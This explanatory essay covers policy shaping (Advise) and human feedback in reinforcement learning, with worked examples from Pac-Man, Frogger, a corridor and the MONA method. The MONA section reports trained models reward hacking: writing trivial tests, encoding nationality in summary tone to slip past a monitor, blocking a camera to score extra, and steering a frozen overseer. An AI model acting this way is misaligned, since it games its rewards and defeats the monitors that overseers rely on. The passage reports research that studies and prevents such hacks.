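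But the sharpness of each policy has to match its real reliability, and Bayesian Q-learning tends to become confident too early. Dearden and colleagues traced this to how the agent updates its distributions. After a move, the agent sees only one reward, say −1, and the next state, so it has to estimate the rest of the total reward from its own distribution for that state. In the simpler of their two update rules, moment updating, the agent treats this partly estimated total as a real observation and raises λ by one. Doubt about the next state then widens the estimated spread of the totals, when it should make the agent less sure of their mean. As a result, the agent stops exploring too soon and may settle on a poor strategy. Their second rule, mixture updating, averages over the possible values of the next state and is more cautious, but it requires numerical integration.

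In Advise, labels have too little influence when the agent becomes confident in π_R too early. If a few bad games drive π_R to 0.997 for down and 0.001 for each other move, the probability of up is only 0.06, compared with 0.780 in the example with the same labels. An agent that estimates π_R by counting will sometimes find that up won none of the rounds. The probability of up is then exactly zero, and no number of "right" labels can change it.

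The sampling variants also did badly in the original tests. In a maze where the agent had to collect flags on the way to a goal, they scored 176 and 122 points in the second 20,000 steps, while ordinary Q-learning with softmax exploration scored 1,024. The best variant, which also weighed how much the agent might gain from learning more about an action, scored about 1,100. These are averages of only ten runs, but they are relevant to Advise because it gets π_R from the same kind of sampling.

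Because Bayesian Q-learning converges too quickly, Griffith and colleagues added an exploration parameter, θ, to the learner and kept the multiplication rule. They took θ from *Competing with Humans at Fantasy Football*, in which Matthews, Ramchurn and Chalkiadakis describe an automated manager that picks teams in an online football game. There, θ sets how uncertain the manager is about a newly generated team. The manager spends too long on new teams if θ is large and neglects them if it is small. Griffith and colleagues tuned θ by hand until Bayesian Q-learning performed close to optimally, and arrived at 0.5 for Pac-Man and 0.0001 for Frogger, a five-thousandfold difference between two small grid games. Ĉ is the only number that Advise needs about the trainer, but θ also affects how much the trainer's labels count. If θ is too small, π_R sharpens early and the agent overrules a good trainer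 based on only a few games.

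## How well does it learn when labels are rare or often wrong?

An Advise agent choosing among four moves may need five labels on the best one to be 95% sure of it if the trainer's consistency is 0.8, and 210 if it is 0.55. How long the agent must play to collect them depends on the feedback likelihood, L. Five labels take about ten visits to the position at L = 0.5 and about fifty at L = 0.1.

A short formula covers every combination. A label on the best move adds κ to that move's score with probability C and subtracts κ with probability 1−C, which makes κ(2C−1) on average. Since a label arrives with probability L, each visit on which the agent makes the best move adds an average of

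L × (2C−1) × κ

to the score. Halving L halves this amount. Moving C halfway towards 0.5 does more damage, because it shrinks 2C−1 and κ together. At C = 0.6 a label is worth 0.081 on average, and at C = 0.55 only 0.020, a quarter as much. An agent can make up for a quiet trainer by playing for longer, but an unreliable trainer soon becomes too slow to be of use.

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found a similar imbalance in agents that take advice about their next move, a different method from Advise. The consistency of the advice affected the final reward much more than its frequency, and extra advice from a poor adviser slightly lowered the reward. An Advise agent with the right value of C should avoid that loss because κ shrinks along with C.

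### Two small games and a simulated trainer

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in the five-by-five Pac-Man and in a four-by-four Frogger. In Frogger the agent must cross a road with two moving cars and two water hazards. It gains 500 points for reaching the far side, loses 500 for getting run over or hopping into the water, and loses 1 for each step. It can move in four directions or stay where it is. The cars start in random places and drive one square per step, always in the same direction.

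The trainer was a simulation, called an oracle. A person marked the best action in every state by hand, and the program gave labels at the L and C set for each test. Each agent played 300 games, and Griffith and colleagues averaged the learning curves of 500 runs. The baseline was Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer. They also compared policy shaping with the same learner using Action Biasing, Control Sharing or reward shaping.

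The scores below compare the reward an agent collected over the 300 games with that of the baseline, Bayesian Q-learning (BQL). Zero means the agent did no better than the baseline. Griffith and colleagues describe the unit as a share of the maximum possible reward "with respect to the BQL baseline", so a score of 1 presumably means the agent closed the whole gap between the baseline and perfect play. If 1 instead meant the entire maximum, the lowest score in the table would be nearly impossible, because an agent that lost every game of Pac-Man would finish only about twice the maximum reward below an agent that won every game.

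| Setting | Visits needed | Game | Advise | Action Biasing | Reward shaping | Control Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (L = 1.0, C = 1.0) | 1 | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Rare labels (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) | 10 | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| | | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Often wrong (L = 1.0, C = 0.55) | 210 | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 | −2.87 |
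| | | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.32 |
| Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) | 10 | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| | | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The second column gives the number of visits needed for 95% confidence when there are four moves to choose from. These numbers come from the arithmetic above, not from the 2013 work.

The original table swaps two headings. It prints L = 0.1 and C = 1.0 under "Reduced Consistency", and L = 1.0 and C = 0.55 under "Reduced Frequency", but Griffith and colleagues pair them the other way round in their text and in the captions of their learning curves. They also describe the third column of numbers, the one with −2.87, as the most extreme case of reduced consistency. The table here follows that reading, which also makes better sense of the numbers, because it is hard to see how flawless labels, however rare, could leave an agent so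 far below one with no trainer.

### What Advise gained

Advise had the best score in six of the eight comparisons. Its scores also follow the number of visits needed. The rare and moderate settings both require about ten visits, and Advise's averages over the two games are close, at 0.19 and 0.18. When the trainer comments on every move but is right only 55% of the time, Advise gains nothing. A position that came up once in every game would collect 300 labels, shared among four moves, and most positions come up far less often. Griffith and colleagues count the lack of gain at 55% as robustness, which is fair only in the sense that the labels did no harm.

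Even with perfect labels, Advise fell short of the maximum because the trainer comments only after the agent has moved. An agent that tries moves at random and drops each one the trainer calls wrong makes, on average, 1.5 mistakes in a position with four moves and 2 in a position with five. Some of those mistakes are fatal, which probably explains part of the difference between the two games, since Frogger has five actions and fewer safe squares.

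A reviewer of the 2013 paper thought these gains too small for the amount of information the trainer supplied. The reviewer wrote that if the oracle gave demonstrations instead, the agent could start from a very good policy and improve it. Griffith and colleagues replied that people can often criticize a move even when they couldn't give a complete and optimal demonstration, and that people aren't confident about what to do in every situation. They also wanted to know what an agent could do with sparse feedback. The objection does hold for the ideal setting, because a trainer who correctly judges every move for 300 games has done far more work than one who plays a few games well.

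### Why the rivals did worse with bad labels

With C at 0.55, almost half of the trainer's labels are wrong. In Pac-Man, Action Biasing and reward shaping fell well below the baseline at this level, and Control Sharing collapsed. In all three methods, the trainer's influence grows with the number of labels, whether or not the labels agree. After ten labels in Action Biasing, a stored "wrong" of −100 becomes a penalty of nearly 1,000 points, more than a win is worth. A Control Sharing agent follows the labels from the first one, regardless of its own experience.

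The comparison was not quite even, because Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C in each setting, but tuned the other methods by hand for the ideal setting and kept those values for the other three. They argued, correctly, that knowing C would not have told them how to set the other methods' parameters. But they could have retuned them for each setting, and they conceded that different values might do better.

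The researchers also tried reward values of 0, 500 and 1,000 for a "right" in Action Biasing. A value of 1,000 beat the baseline in the moderate Pac-Man setting, but at C = 0.55 it did far worse than the baseline. The best value there was 0, which means ignoring the trainer's feedback. A well-tuned Action Biasing agent would therefore have scored 0 in the Pac-Man test where Advise scored −0.01. The difference between them is that Advise reduces the labels' influence automatically once it has C, whereas Action Biasing needs somebody to find the right reward value for each trainer.

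Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, later tested these rivals, but not Advise, in the same five-by-five Pac-Man. None of them collapsed at L = 1 and C = 0.55. Action Biasing and Control Sharing did nearly as well as the best method in the test, and reward shaping matched ordinary Q-learning. But the set-up was gentler, with a reward of 10 for each piece of feedback instead of 100, and an influence that faded over 30,000 games. Their trainer also named the best action, which is more informative than judging the action the agent took. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, random feedback on every step hurt all the methods badly, and the Control Sharing agent never converged. The −2.87 result therefore comes from one choice of parameters, but the weakness behind it seems real, since it also appeared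 in a different task with different settings.

In the moderate Pac-Man setting, Action Biasing scored 0.25 and Advise scored 0.13. Griffith and colleagues partly attribute this to Action Biasing's "overly influential feedback policy", which pushes the agent harder towards the goal while labels are frequent enough to correct the errors it causes. Their test of wrong values for C supports this explanation.

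### A wrong guess about the trainer

With a real person, Ĉ will rarely equal C. Griffith and colleagues kept the trainer at L = 0.5 and C = 0.8 and ran Advise with Ĉ at 0.55, 0.8 and 1.0 in both games.

At Ĉ = 0.55 the agents learned hardly any faster than the baseline. Each label then carries a weight of 0.20 instead of 1.39, so the agent ignores most of the information in a fairly good trainer's labels. An underestimate is safe as long as Ĉ stays above 0.5, because at worst it leaves the agent with only its own learning.

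Overestimating C made the agents learn faster. This can happen even if Advise already weighs the labels correctly, because it draws each move at random from the combined policy. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.877 to going up still makes some other move 12% of the time. If the 0.877 is accurate, the agent makes the best move about 78% of the time, whereas it would do so 88% of the time if it always went up. Raising Ĉ pushes the policy towards the move with the most net approvals. At exactly 1.0 the formula breaks down when labels conflict, so the program presumably used the limit or a value just below 1.0. The agent then in effect follows the net count and uses its own experience only to break ties.

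Following the net count this closely works while labels keep arriving. Suppose the trainer mistakenly says "right" when Pac-Man moves down, so the agent keeps moving down. At L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, each repeat brings on average 0.4 "wrong" labels and 0.1 "right" ones, so three or four repeats cancel the mistake. At L = 0.01, cancelling it takes about 170 repeats, and the agent loses a game each time if moving down is fatal. An agent with an accurate Ĉ would use its own losses to overrule a single label much sooner, but at Ĉ = 1.0 no amount of experience can overrule it.

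Griffith and colleagues acknowledged that overestimating how often the trainer's labels are correct can lead to a suboptimal policy when feedback is very infrequent. They still recommended "the closest overestimate" of the true value, following a reviewer's suggestion. In a shorter version of the work, they called the boost from overestimating slight and recommended an estimate as close to the truth as possible. The second recommendation is safer, because the only overestimate they tested was for a good trainer who gave feedback often.

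Overestimating C does harm when the trainer is poor, as in the tests where Yamagata and colleagues fixed Ĉ at 0.8. If a trainer labels at random, the "right" and "wrong" counts for a move will differ by four or more about half the time after twenty labels. An agent with Ĉ at 0.8 treats a difference of four as odds of 256 to 1 for or against the move, although the difference is due to chance. The obvious remedy is to let the agent estimate C while it learns, which Griffith and colleagues left for future work.

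Advisers can also say how sure they are of each piece of advice. Dagenais and David (2024) had them do this for the game Frozen Lake in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. An opinion about a move consists of a belief b that the move is good, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. The formula b + a × u turns the opinion into a probability, where a is the base rate, the probability that the move is good before anyone gives an opinion. With four moves and a base rate of 0.25, an adviser with a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4 gives the move a probability of 0.7. An adviser who knows nothing gives it 0.25, the same probability it would have without labels. Recording "I don't know" as 0.5 would instead slightly favor the move, because 0.5 is above the base rate.

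Dagenais and David combined these opinions with the agent's policy and found that even uncertain advice from simulated and human advisers improved learning. However, Frozen Lake is a favourable test for advice because its only reward is a single point at the goal, so an unadvised agent has no reward to learn from until it gets there.

### A larger Frogger

Griffith and colleagues also tested whether each method's parameters carried over from a small game to a bigger one, a six-by-six version of Frogger with four cars. This version had 33,360 states, too many to label by hand. To create the oracle, they ran Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 games each and took the highest-valued action in each state. A label therefore counted as right if it agreed with what this long-trained learner had found. They used labels at the moderate setting and kept every method's parameters unchanged from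 the small game.

Over 50,000 games, Advise stayed above the baseline, which had no trainer. Action Biasing, Control Sharing and reward shaping performed about the same as the baseline, probably because the influence of each label fades too quickly in those methods, while labels in Advise don't expire. If an agent visited all 33,360 states equally often, it would return to a given one about every 33,000 steps, but the bonus from one label is gone after 1,000. Real play visits some states more often than others, but in most states the label will have expired by the time the agent needs it again.

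The result shows that the competing methods' parameters have to be set again for each game, which is inconvenient, but it doesn't show that these methods fail in large games. Griffith and colleagues say that giving feedback a stronger influence that decays more slowly would restore the methods' performance, but that someone would have to find the values by hand.

### Labels rarer than one move in ten

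In the 2013 tests, the rarest feedback was a label on 10% of moves, and those labels were always right. A reviewer asked for tests with likelihoods below 1%, which is closer to what a person would tolerate, but the published work has none. Such tests would probably have shown very little, because the agents played only 300 games. At L = 0.01, a perfect trainer needs about 100 visits to give one label on a move, and a trainer with C = 0.8 needs about 500 to give five.

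Yu and colleagues tested the rival methods at L = 0.01, with C = 0.8. In Pac-Man the differences between the methods were very minor, even over 30,000 games. On the pole-balancing task all of them learned faster than plain Q-learning. That task has only two actions, and a push that is right in one position is usually right in the next few, so a little feedback helps a lot.

When labels are scarce, it matters when and where the trainer gives them. In Pac-Man, Yu and colleagues found feedback at the start of training far more efficient than the same feedback spread over the whole run or saved for the end. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) compared every way of allocating a fixed number of labels in very small problems, one with 16 states, and found that the choice of states strongly affected how good the learned policy was. Those labels were reward values, not judgments of actions, but the result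 probably carries over. Griffith and colleagues' L does not account for when or where feedback is given, because their oracle gives it at random and is as likely to do so in a safe corner as next to the ghost.

A label in Advise also covers only one action in one state. If the trainer says "right" when Pac-Man goes up, the agent learns nothing about the square above, even when the same move is right there too. The method in *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) applies the trainer's input to more states. When the trainer says "go right", the agent goes right for several steps and stores that advice for every state it passes through. Krening reports that this agent could learn faster than a policy shaping agent from less instruction. The simulated trainers for both agents used the same list of advised actions, but the policy shaping agent was told only whether its move matched the list.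 So the advantage comes partly from the richer input, and the drawback is that the advice sometimes carries over into states where it no longer fits.

### Small games and simulated people

Two of the three reviewers said the games were simple, and one called them "too easy". Griffith and colleagues answered that they had designed the tests to show how Advise copes with different kinds of feedback, and that the results justified trying harder problems. Easy games may understate how much labels help. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), a neural-network agent had to find an object in a maze modelled on Minecraft and could take advice from a simulated trainer. On the easy map even perfect advice made no difference, because the agent found the best route without it. On the harder map the agent learned faster with advice.

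The simulated trainer is the more serious limitation. It behaves exactly as Advise assumes a trainer does, so the tests show that the method works when its assumptions about the trainer hold. Researchers still use this kind of trainer. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) includes a robustness test that flips each "good" or "bad" with a fixed probability, which amounts to setting C, although other tests in the paper use trainers that err in different ways.

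Agents don't always learn better from a simulated trainer than from a real one. Yu and colleagues recruited ten volunteers to give feedback in Pac-Man and found that agents did better with them than with an oracle that gave feedback at the same stage of training. The oracle accepted only one way of winning and marked every other winning move as bad, while the volunteers sometimes approved of several winning moves.

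## Why is there nothing to gain by collecting praise?

Reward shaping trailed Advise in seven of eight comparisons in 2013. Griffith and colleagues added that even those scores are misleading, because an agent that treats praise as reward can get stuck in an infinite loop, returning for more praise if that earns more reward than finishing the task.

### How praise spreads backwards

Suppose a corridor has two squares, A and B, and an exit beyond B. The agent starts in A and can step forward or back, though a step back from A only bumps into the wall. The game gives 10 points for leaving through the exit, which ends the game, and no points for any other move. The trainer says "good" after every step forward and nothing after a step back. The agent counts each "good" as +1 and discounts later points by a factor of 0.99 per step.

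After each move, the agent updates its Q-value estimate towards a target, which is the points it just received plus 0.99 times its highest estimate in the square it has reached. To keep the numbers simple, this example sets the estimate equal to the target.

In the first game the agent walks straight out. Its estimate for the step forward in A becomes 1, because it knows nothing about B yet, and its estimate for leaving from B becomes 11. In the second game it steps forward from A again, and the target now includes what it has learned about B, so the estimate becomes 1 + 0.99 × 11 = 11.89. If it then tries a step back from B, it earns nothing but returns to A, where 11.89 is available, so the estimate for stepping back becomes 0.99 × 11.89 = 11.77. This is higher than the 11 for leaving, so the agent turns back again, and each round trip raises both estimates further.

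The estimates stop rising when they reach the true value of going back and forth forever. An agent that does this gets one point on every second step, so the value from A is 1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50. The agent would prefer to leave only if the reward for exiting were at least about 49 times the reward from one "good".

The trainer in this example behaves in an ordinary way. Circling earns more reward than leaving because the trainer gives no feedback on the steps back, and the trainer would have to punish those steps very consistently to change that. Even if the trainer praises every step forward and answers three out of four steps back with −1, circling from B is worth about 12, compared with 11 for leaving.

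Programmed rewards can cause the same trouble. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of teaching an agent to ride a bicycle. Their agent gained points whenever it headed towards the goal and lost none when it headed the other way, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

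Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The extra reward for moving from s to the next state s′ must then be

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount, here 0.99. An extra reward of this form never changes which policy is best.

The potentials cancel along any route. The first step adds γΦ(second state) − Φ(first state). The next step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(third state) − γΦ(second state), so the second state's potential drops out. The same happens at every later step. If the exit has a potential of zero, only −Φ(first state) remains, which is the same for every route. Klassen likewise shows that the extra reward lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s), so the ranking of the moves doesn't change.

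In the corridor, let the potential be 0 at the exit, −1 at B and −1.99 at A. Each step forward then adds 1 to the reward, the same amount as the trainer's praise did, but the step back from B to A subtracts 0.97. The table gives the value of three plans for an agent standing in B.

| How the agent uses "good" | Leave now | Step back once, then leave | Circle for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 10 | 9.80 | 0 |
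| Praise as +1 reward | 11 | 11.77 | 49.75 |
| Reward from potentials | 11 | 10.80 | 1 |
| Labels in Advise | 10 | 9.80 | 0 |

With potentials, circling forever is worth 1 point instead of almost 50. Each plan is worth exactly one point more than it would be without a trainer, so leaving is still best.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless we know something more about the game. Human praise will almost never be a difference of potentials. The trainer in the corridor would have to subtract 0.97 for every step back from B, and if the corridor were a square longer, 0.95 for every step back from A. Griffith and colleagues also argue that real feedback is too infrequent and inconsistent to meet this condition.

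Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with the potentials as its first Q-values. This safe form of shaping therefore works like a better first guess about each state. Praise that gives reward on every visit is different because the agent can keep collecting it.

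### The same labels in Advise

An Advise agent in the corridor hears "good" just as often. At C = 0.8, three "right" labels for stepping forward in A raise the odds of that action to 64 to 1, and one "right" label for leaving from B raises its odds to 4 to 1. But the agent updates its Q-values using only the game's rewards, so leaving from B is worth 10 and stepping back is worth 9.80, the same as without a trainer.

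If the agent steps back anyway, the trainer praises its next step forward, and this adds one "right" label for that step in A. The agent becomes slightly more confident that stepping forward is best in A, which it already believed. Its choice in B depends on the labels for B and on the game's points, and more praise in A changes neither.

Labels affect what the agent learns only indirectly, by changing which moves it tries and so which Q-values it estimates well. They add nothing to the Q-values themselves. Action Biasing and Control Sharing share this advantage, so the argument supports applying feedback to the policy in general, not just Advise.

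### Loops in the 2013 games

Griffith and colleagues ran into loops like those in the corridor when they tested reward shaping in Frogger. Their agent fell into loops whenever a "right" was worth more than 1 point, so they settled on 1. Praise that small can hardly help, which may be why reward shaping gained so little there.

Their settings suggest why the limit was so low. The agent's stored labels faded as in Action Biasing, but the agent added their value to the reward on every later visit. Suppose a "right" is worth 10 points and the trainer praises one hop twice, then says nothing more. Hopping back and forth over that spot is worth about 850 points, even after subtracting 1 point for each step, while crossing the road is worth about 500. If a "right" is worth 1 point, the same loop has a negative total, because the step penalties exceed the stored praise. This also fits their remark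 that loops arise when feedback is infrequent or inconsistent, since a trainer who labels every move correctly would soon call the hop back "wrong".

In Pac-Man, Griffith and colleagues could keep a "right" label at 100 points because of the ghost. Pac-Man moved back and forth between two adjacent cells until the ghost came near and drove him elsewhere on the map, so the reward-shaping scores depended partly on the ghost breaking up these loops. Because of this problem, they left reward shaping out of their next test, on how the value of a label affects learning.

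### Where the argument stops

An Advise agent has no reason to go back for praise, but wrong feedback can still make it loop. Suppose the trainer mistakenly calls the step back from B "right" once, and the agent has learned nothing yet from the game. At C = 0.8 it turns back four times out of five, so it makes four round trips on average before it leaves. After three such mistakes it averages 64. Each trip gives the trainer another chance to correct the label, so the loop lasts only if the trainer has gone away or keeps making the same mistake.

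The outcome then depends on how the agent turns its Q-values into a policy. An agent that samples from distributions grows more certain that leaving is better, and this certainty eventually outweighs any fixed number of wrong labels. This doesn't happen with a softmax. Leaving is better by only 0.2 points, while one net "right" acts as a bonus of about 2.1 points at the temperature Cederborg and colleagues used. With the one-best formula, a softmax agent still turns back 78% of the time however long it has played, because neither number changes.

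The argument also doesn't cover the game's own reward. If the game gave a point for each step forward in the corridor, as the first bicycle reward did, an Advise agent would learn to circle for those points. The trainer could call the steps back "wrong", and each net "wrong" would cut their odds by a factor of four, but the agent's own evidence for circling would keep growing too.

The protection holds only if developers never add up the labels as points. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the trainer's response, +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, and has an agent maximize the predicted total over many steps. The agent can then earn 50 points by circling again. Developers who turn users' thumbs-up clicks into a reward for a language model run this risk if they credit a reply with the approval of later ones. An agent that picks the move with the highest predicted immediate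 response, as TAMER does, gains nothing by circling.

### Agents that act on approval alone

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a general proposal of this kind in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines the approval-directed agent as one that picks the action its human operator would rate highest "upon reflection". The agent uses approval as Advise uses labels, but it has no environment reward. It doesn't plan to reach a state where more approval is available. Any foresight has to come from the operator, who rates an action highly because of where it is likely to lead.

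Christiano also saw a problem with marking only the best action. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that its operator knows whether it will. If the operator gives the best action a 1 and all others a 0, driving across is 99% likely to get the 1, so the agent drives. Advise has the same weakness, since its labels don't show how bad a mistake is. A graded rating avoids the problem if it scores a fatal mistake far below a detour.

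Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Its target is reward hacking, where an agent earns a high reward by behaviour its designers would not want, and specifically hacks that take several steps, such as disabling a check first and profiting from it later. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus everything that follows. MONA trains each action on

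r_MONA = rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for the action and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for what comes after. No credit arrives from later steps. In the corridor, with the trainer's "good" as approval, leaving from B would score 11 and stepping back would score 0, so a MONA agent leaves.

Unlike Advise, MONA uses approval that is a number rather than a label, so the overseer has to choose a scale. But MONA also removes the planning that an Advise agent does with the game's reward, and so prevents the loops that a flawed game reward would encourage. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current state and current approval, but not later states or rewards. They also show that if the approval equals the value an expert could obtain from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

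### What MONA's experiments found

The three experiments gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards and changed only whether credit flowed back from later steps.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training rewards easy tests, because they raise the score of the code that comes next. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was asked to sort a list. It repeated one test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA received less training reward but scored higher on independent tests. The set-up was somewhat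 artificial, since Farquhar and colleagues told the model to be a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve.

The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarized an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality always did. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible score without nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, with monitor penalties below 0.002 out of 1, because it hid nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant, for whom the correct decision was rejection, than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score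 fell sharply, but MONA's did not.

Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent still hid nationality. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention it before training, so the experiment is weak evidence that monitors teach models to hide things.

The third experiment is the closest to the corridor. On a four-by-four grid, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted one box in the hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. An agent trained with MONA's single-step horizon pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers started from an agent that always blocked the camera, training with MONA removed the habit, so the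 method can correct this behavior as well as prevent it.

The overseer has to base approval on their own judgment of the action, not on its outcome. To test this, the researchers replaced the overseer in the loan task with a frozen copy of the model that made the decision, and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen model, and nationality again influenced the decisions. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and scores each step by it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning. Similarly, a trainer who says "wrong" only because the ghost has just caught Pac-Man is judging the outcome instead of the action.

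### Objections and follow-up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. A penalty on long code removed the incentive to do this, but MONA did not. In *MONA*, a blog post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also concede that training does not guarantee what an agent will do. A model might form goals of its own and commit its later steps to them, although nothing in the training rewards this. They trace that worry to Richard Ngo's earlier criticism of myopic training. MONA also reduces performance. It would probably not find a plan like AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert players, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

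A commenter on the post asked whether a computer-using agent trained this way would learn to fool its judges with actions that look good but accomplish nothing. One person replied that an overseer might approve a click on the wrong link but would then approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient, not useless. Another argued that fooling a person about a single step is harder than fooling them about the result of weeks of work. Both replies are plausible for agents weaker than their overseers. They apply less well to an agent that understands its judges better than the judges understand the task, which is the case MONA is meant for.

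There is still little independent evidence. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, repackaged the published code for the camera task. In the original team's released data, agents trained the ordinary way with a neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and did the intended thing in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA blocked it in 0.0% and did the intended thing in 99.9%. Heath did not retrain the agents, so these figures confirm what the original team reported but are not a new replication.

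Heath's new experiments replaced the perfect overseer with one learned from examples. The best run never blocked the camera, but it pushed in a single box as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had 1,536 training steps, against roughly a million in the original, and an agent that mostly fails at the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it. The learned overseer also relied on information about the hack, which MONA is supposed to do without. Heath trained one model to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, then subtracted the second prediction from the first.

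## What if the trainer's reliability is unknown, or trainers disagree?

Advise needs a value for the trainer's consistency. The 2013 experiments gave it the true value, but with a real person the agent has to estimate that value. The labels contain some evidence, because a trainer who guesses contradicts himself and other trainers more often than a careful one does.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

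The standard method comes from medical statistics. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers made errors in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their method alternates two steps:

1. Estimate the true answer to each question, giving more weight to the more reliable observers.
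2. Estimate each observer's reliability from how often they agree with those answers.

The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. This is expectation-maximization (EM), which Dawid and Skene call a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that best fit the data.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl label the same 20 moves. They all agree on 8, and Anna is outvoted on 1, Ben on 2 and Carl on 9. If the majority label is the first guess at the truth, Anna was right on 19 moves, Ben on 18 and Carl on 11, which gives them consistencies of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.55 and label weights of 2.94, 2.20 and 0.20. On the one move where Anna was outvoted, her label weighs more than the other two together (2.94 against 2.40), so the probability that she was right is 0.63. The next round starts from these revised answers.

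A single trainer's labels also give information about C if the trainer judges the same move repeatedly. Eight "right" labels and two "wrong" ones for one move suggest that C is about 0.8, or else about 0.2. But a trainer who has misunderstood the game may make the same mistake every time, and these consistent labels will make the estimate of C too high.

### Reliable or reversed?

We can't always tell from labels alone whether a trainer is reliable or usually wrong. Suppose Pac-Man is in a corridor where he can only go up or down, and the trainer says "right" after 80% of the moves up and 20% of the moves down. Perhaps up is best and C is 0.8, or perhaps down is best, C is 0.2, and the trainer wrongly approves 80% of the moves up. Each label is equally probable under both explanations, so more labels don't help. More trainers don't help either, because swapping the best action in every state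 and replacing every trainer's C with 1−C fits the labels just as well.

In *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019), an agent learned from a simulated teacher's feedback alone. It converged completely when fewer than half of the labels were wrong and failed when half or more were. When labels were usually wrong, the agent had no way to detect this and reverse them.

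Three things can break the tie. The first is having more than two actions, provided exactly one is best. With four moves, a reliable trainer approves of one and rejects three, while a reversed trainer approves of three and rejects one. If each move is equally likely beforehand to be the best, and the trainer labels each move once, marking "up" as right and the others as wrong, those labels are about six times as probable at C = 0.8 as at C = 0.2.

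This evidence depends heavily on the one-best assumption. A lenient trainer who approves of three decent moves and rejects one bad move gives the same labels as a reversed trainer would. An agent that assumes a single best action would conclude that the trainer is reversed and that the bad move is the best one. If the agent uses the per-action formula with a prior of one half for each move, the labels fit a reliable trainer and a reversed one equally well, however many moves there are.

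The agent's own reward can also break the tie, since the agent loses 500 points if it moves down into a ghost, whatever the trainer says. A prior on C can break it too, such as the assumption that most people who volunteer to train an agent are right more than half the time.

### Several trainers, some of them adversarial

Yamagata and colleagues used the agent's reward to break the tie in their 2021 extension of Advise, building on a version that Yamagata and colleagues had proposed in 2019 for the wearable device. The agent estimates C separately for each trainer and each move it has labels for:

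C = (P₁ × n₊ + P₀ × n₋) / (n₊ + n₋).

P₁ is the current probability that the move is the best one, and P₀ is 1 − P₁. In the formula, each "right" counts as a correct label with weight P₁, and each "wrong" with weight P₀. The agent then uses the new C to recompute P₁ from the labels and its learned policy π_R, and repeats both steps. It starts at C = 0.5, where labels have no effect, so the first P₁ equals π_R.

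This gives the agent's own opinion a lot of influence over the estimate of C. Suppose a trainer labeled up "right" three times and "wrong" once, and didn't label the other moves. If π_R assigns a probability of 0.6 to up, the first estimate of C is 0.55, and further rounds raise it to about 0.69. If π_R assigns a probability of only 0.1 to up, as in the earlier example where the agent had lost a couple of games by going up, the same four labels give a first estimate of 0.30, which settles at about 0.26. Because that is below 0.5, the agent treats a good trainer's labels as reversed.

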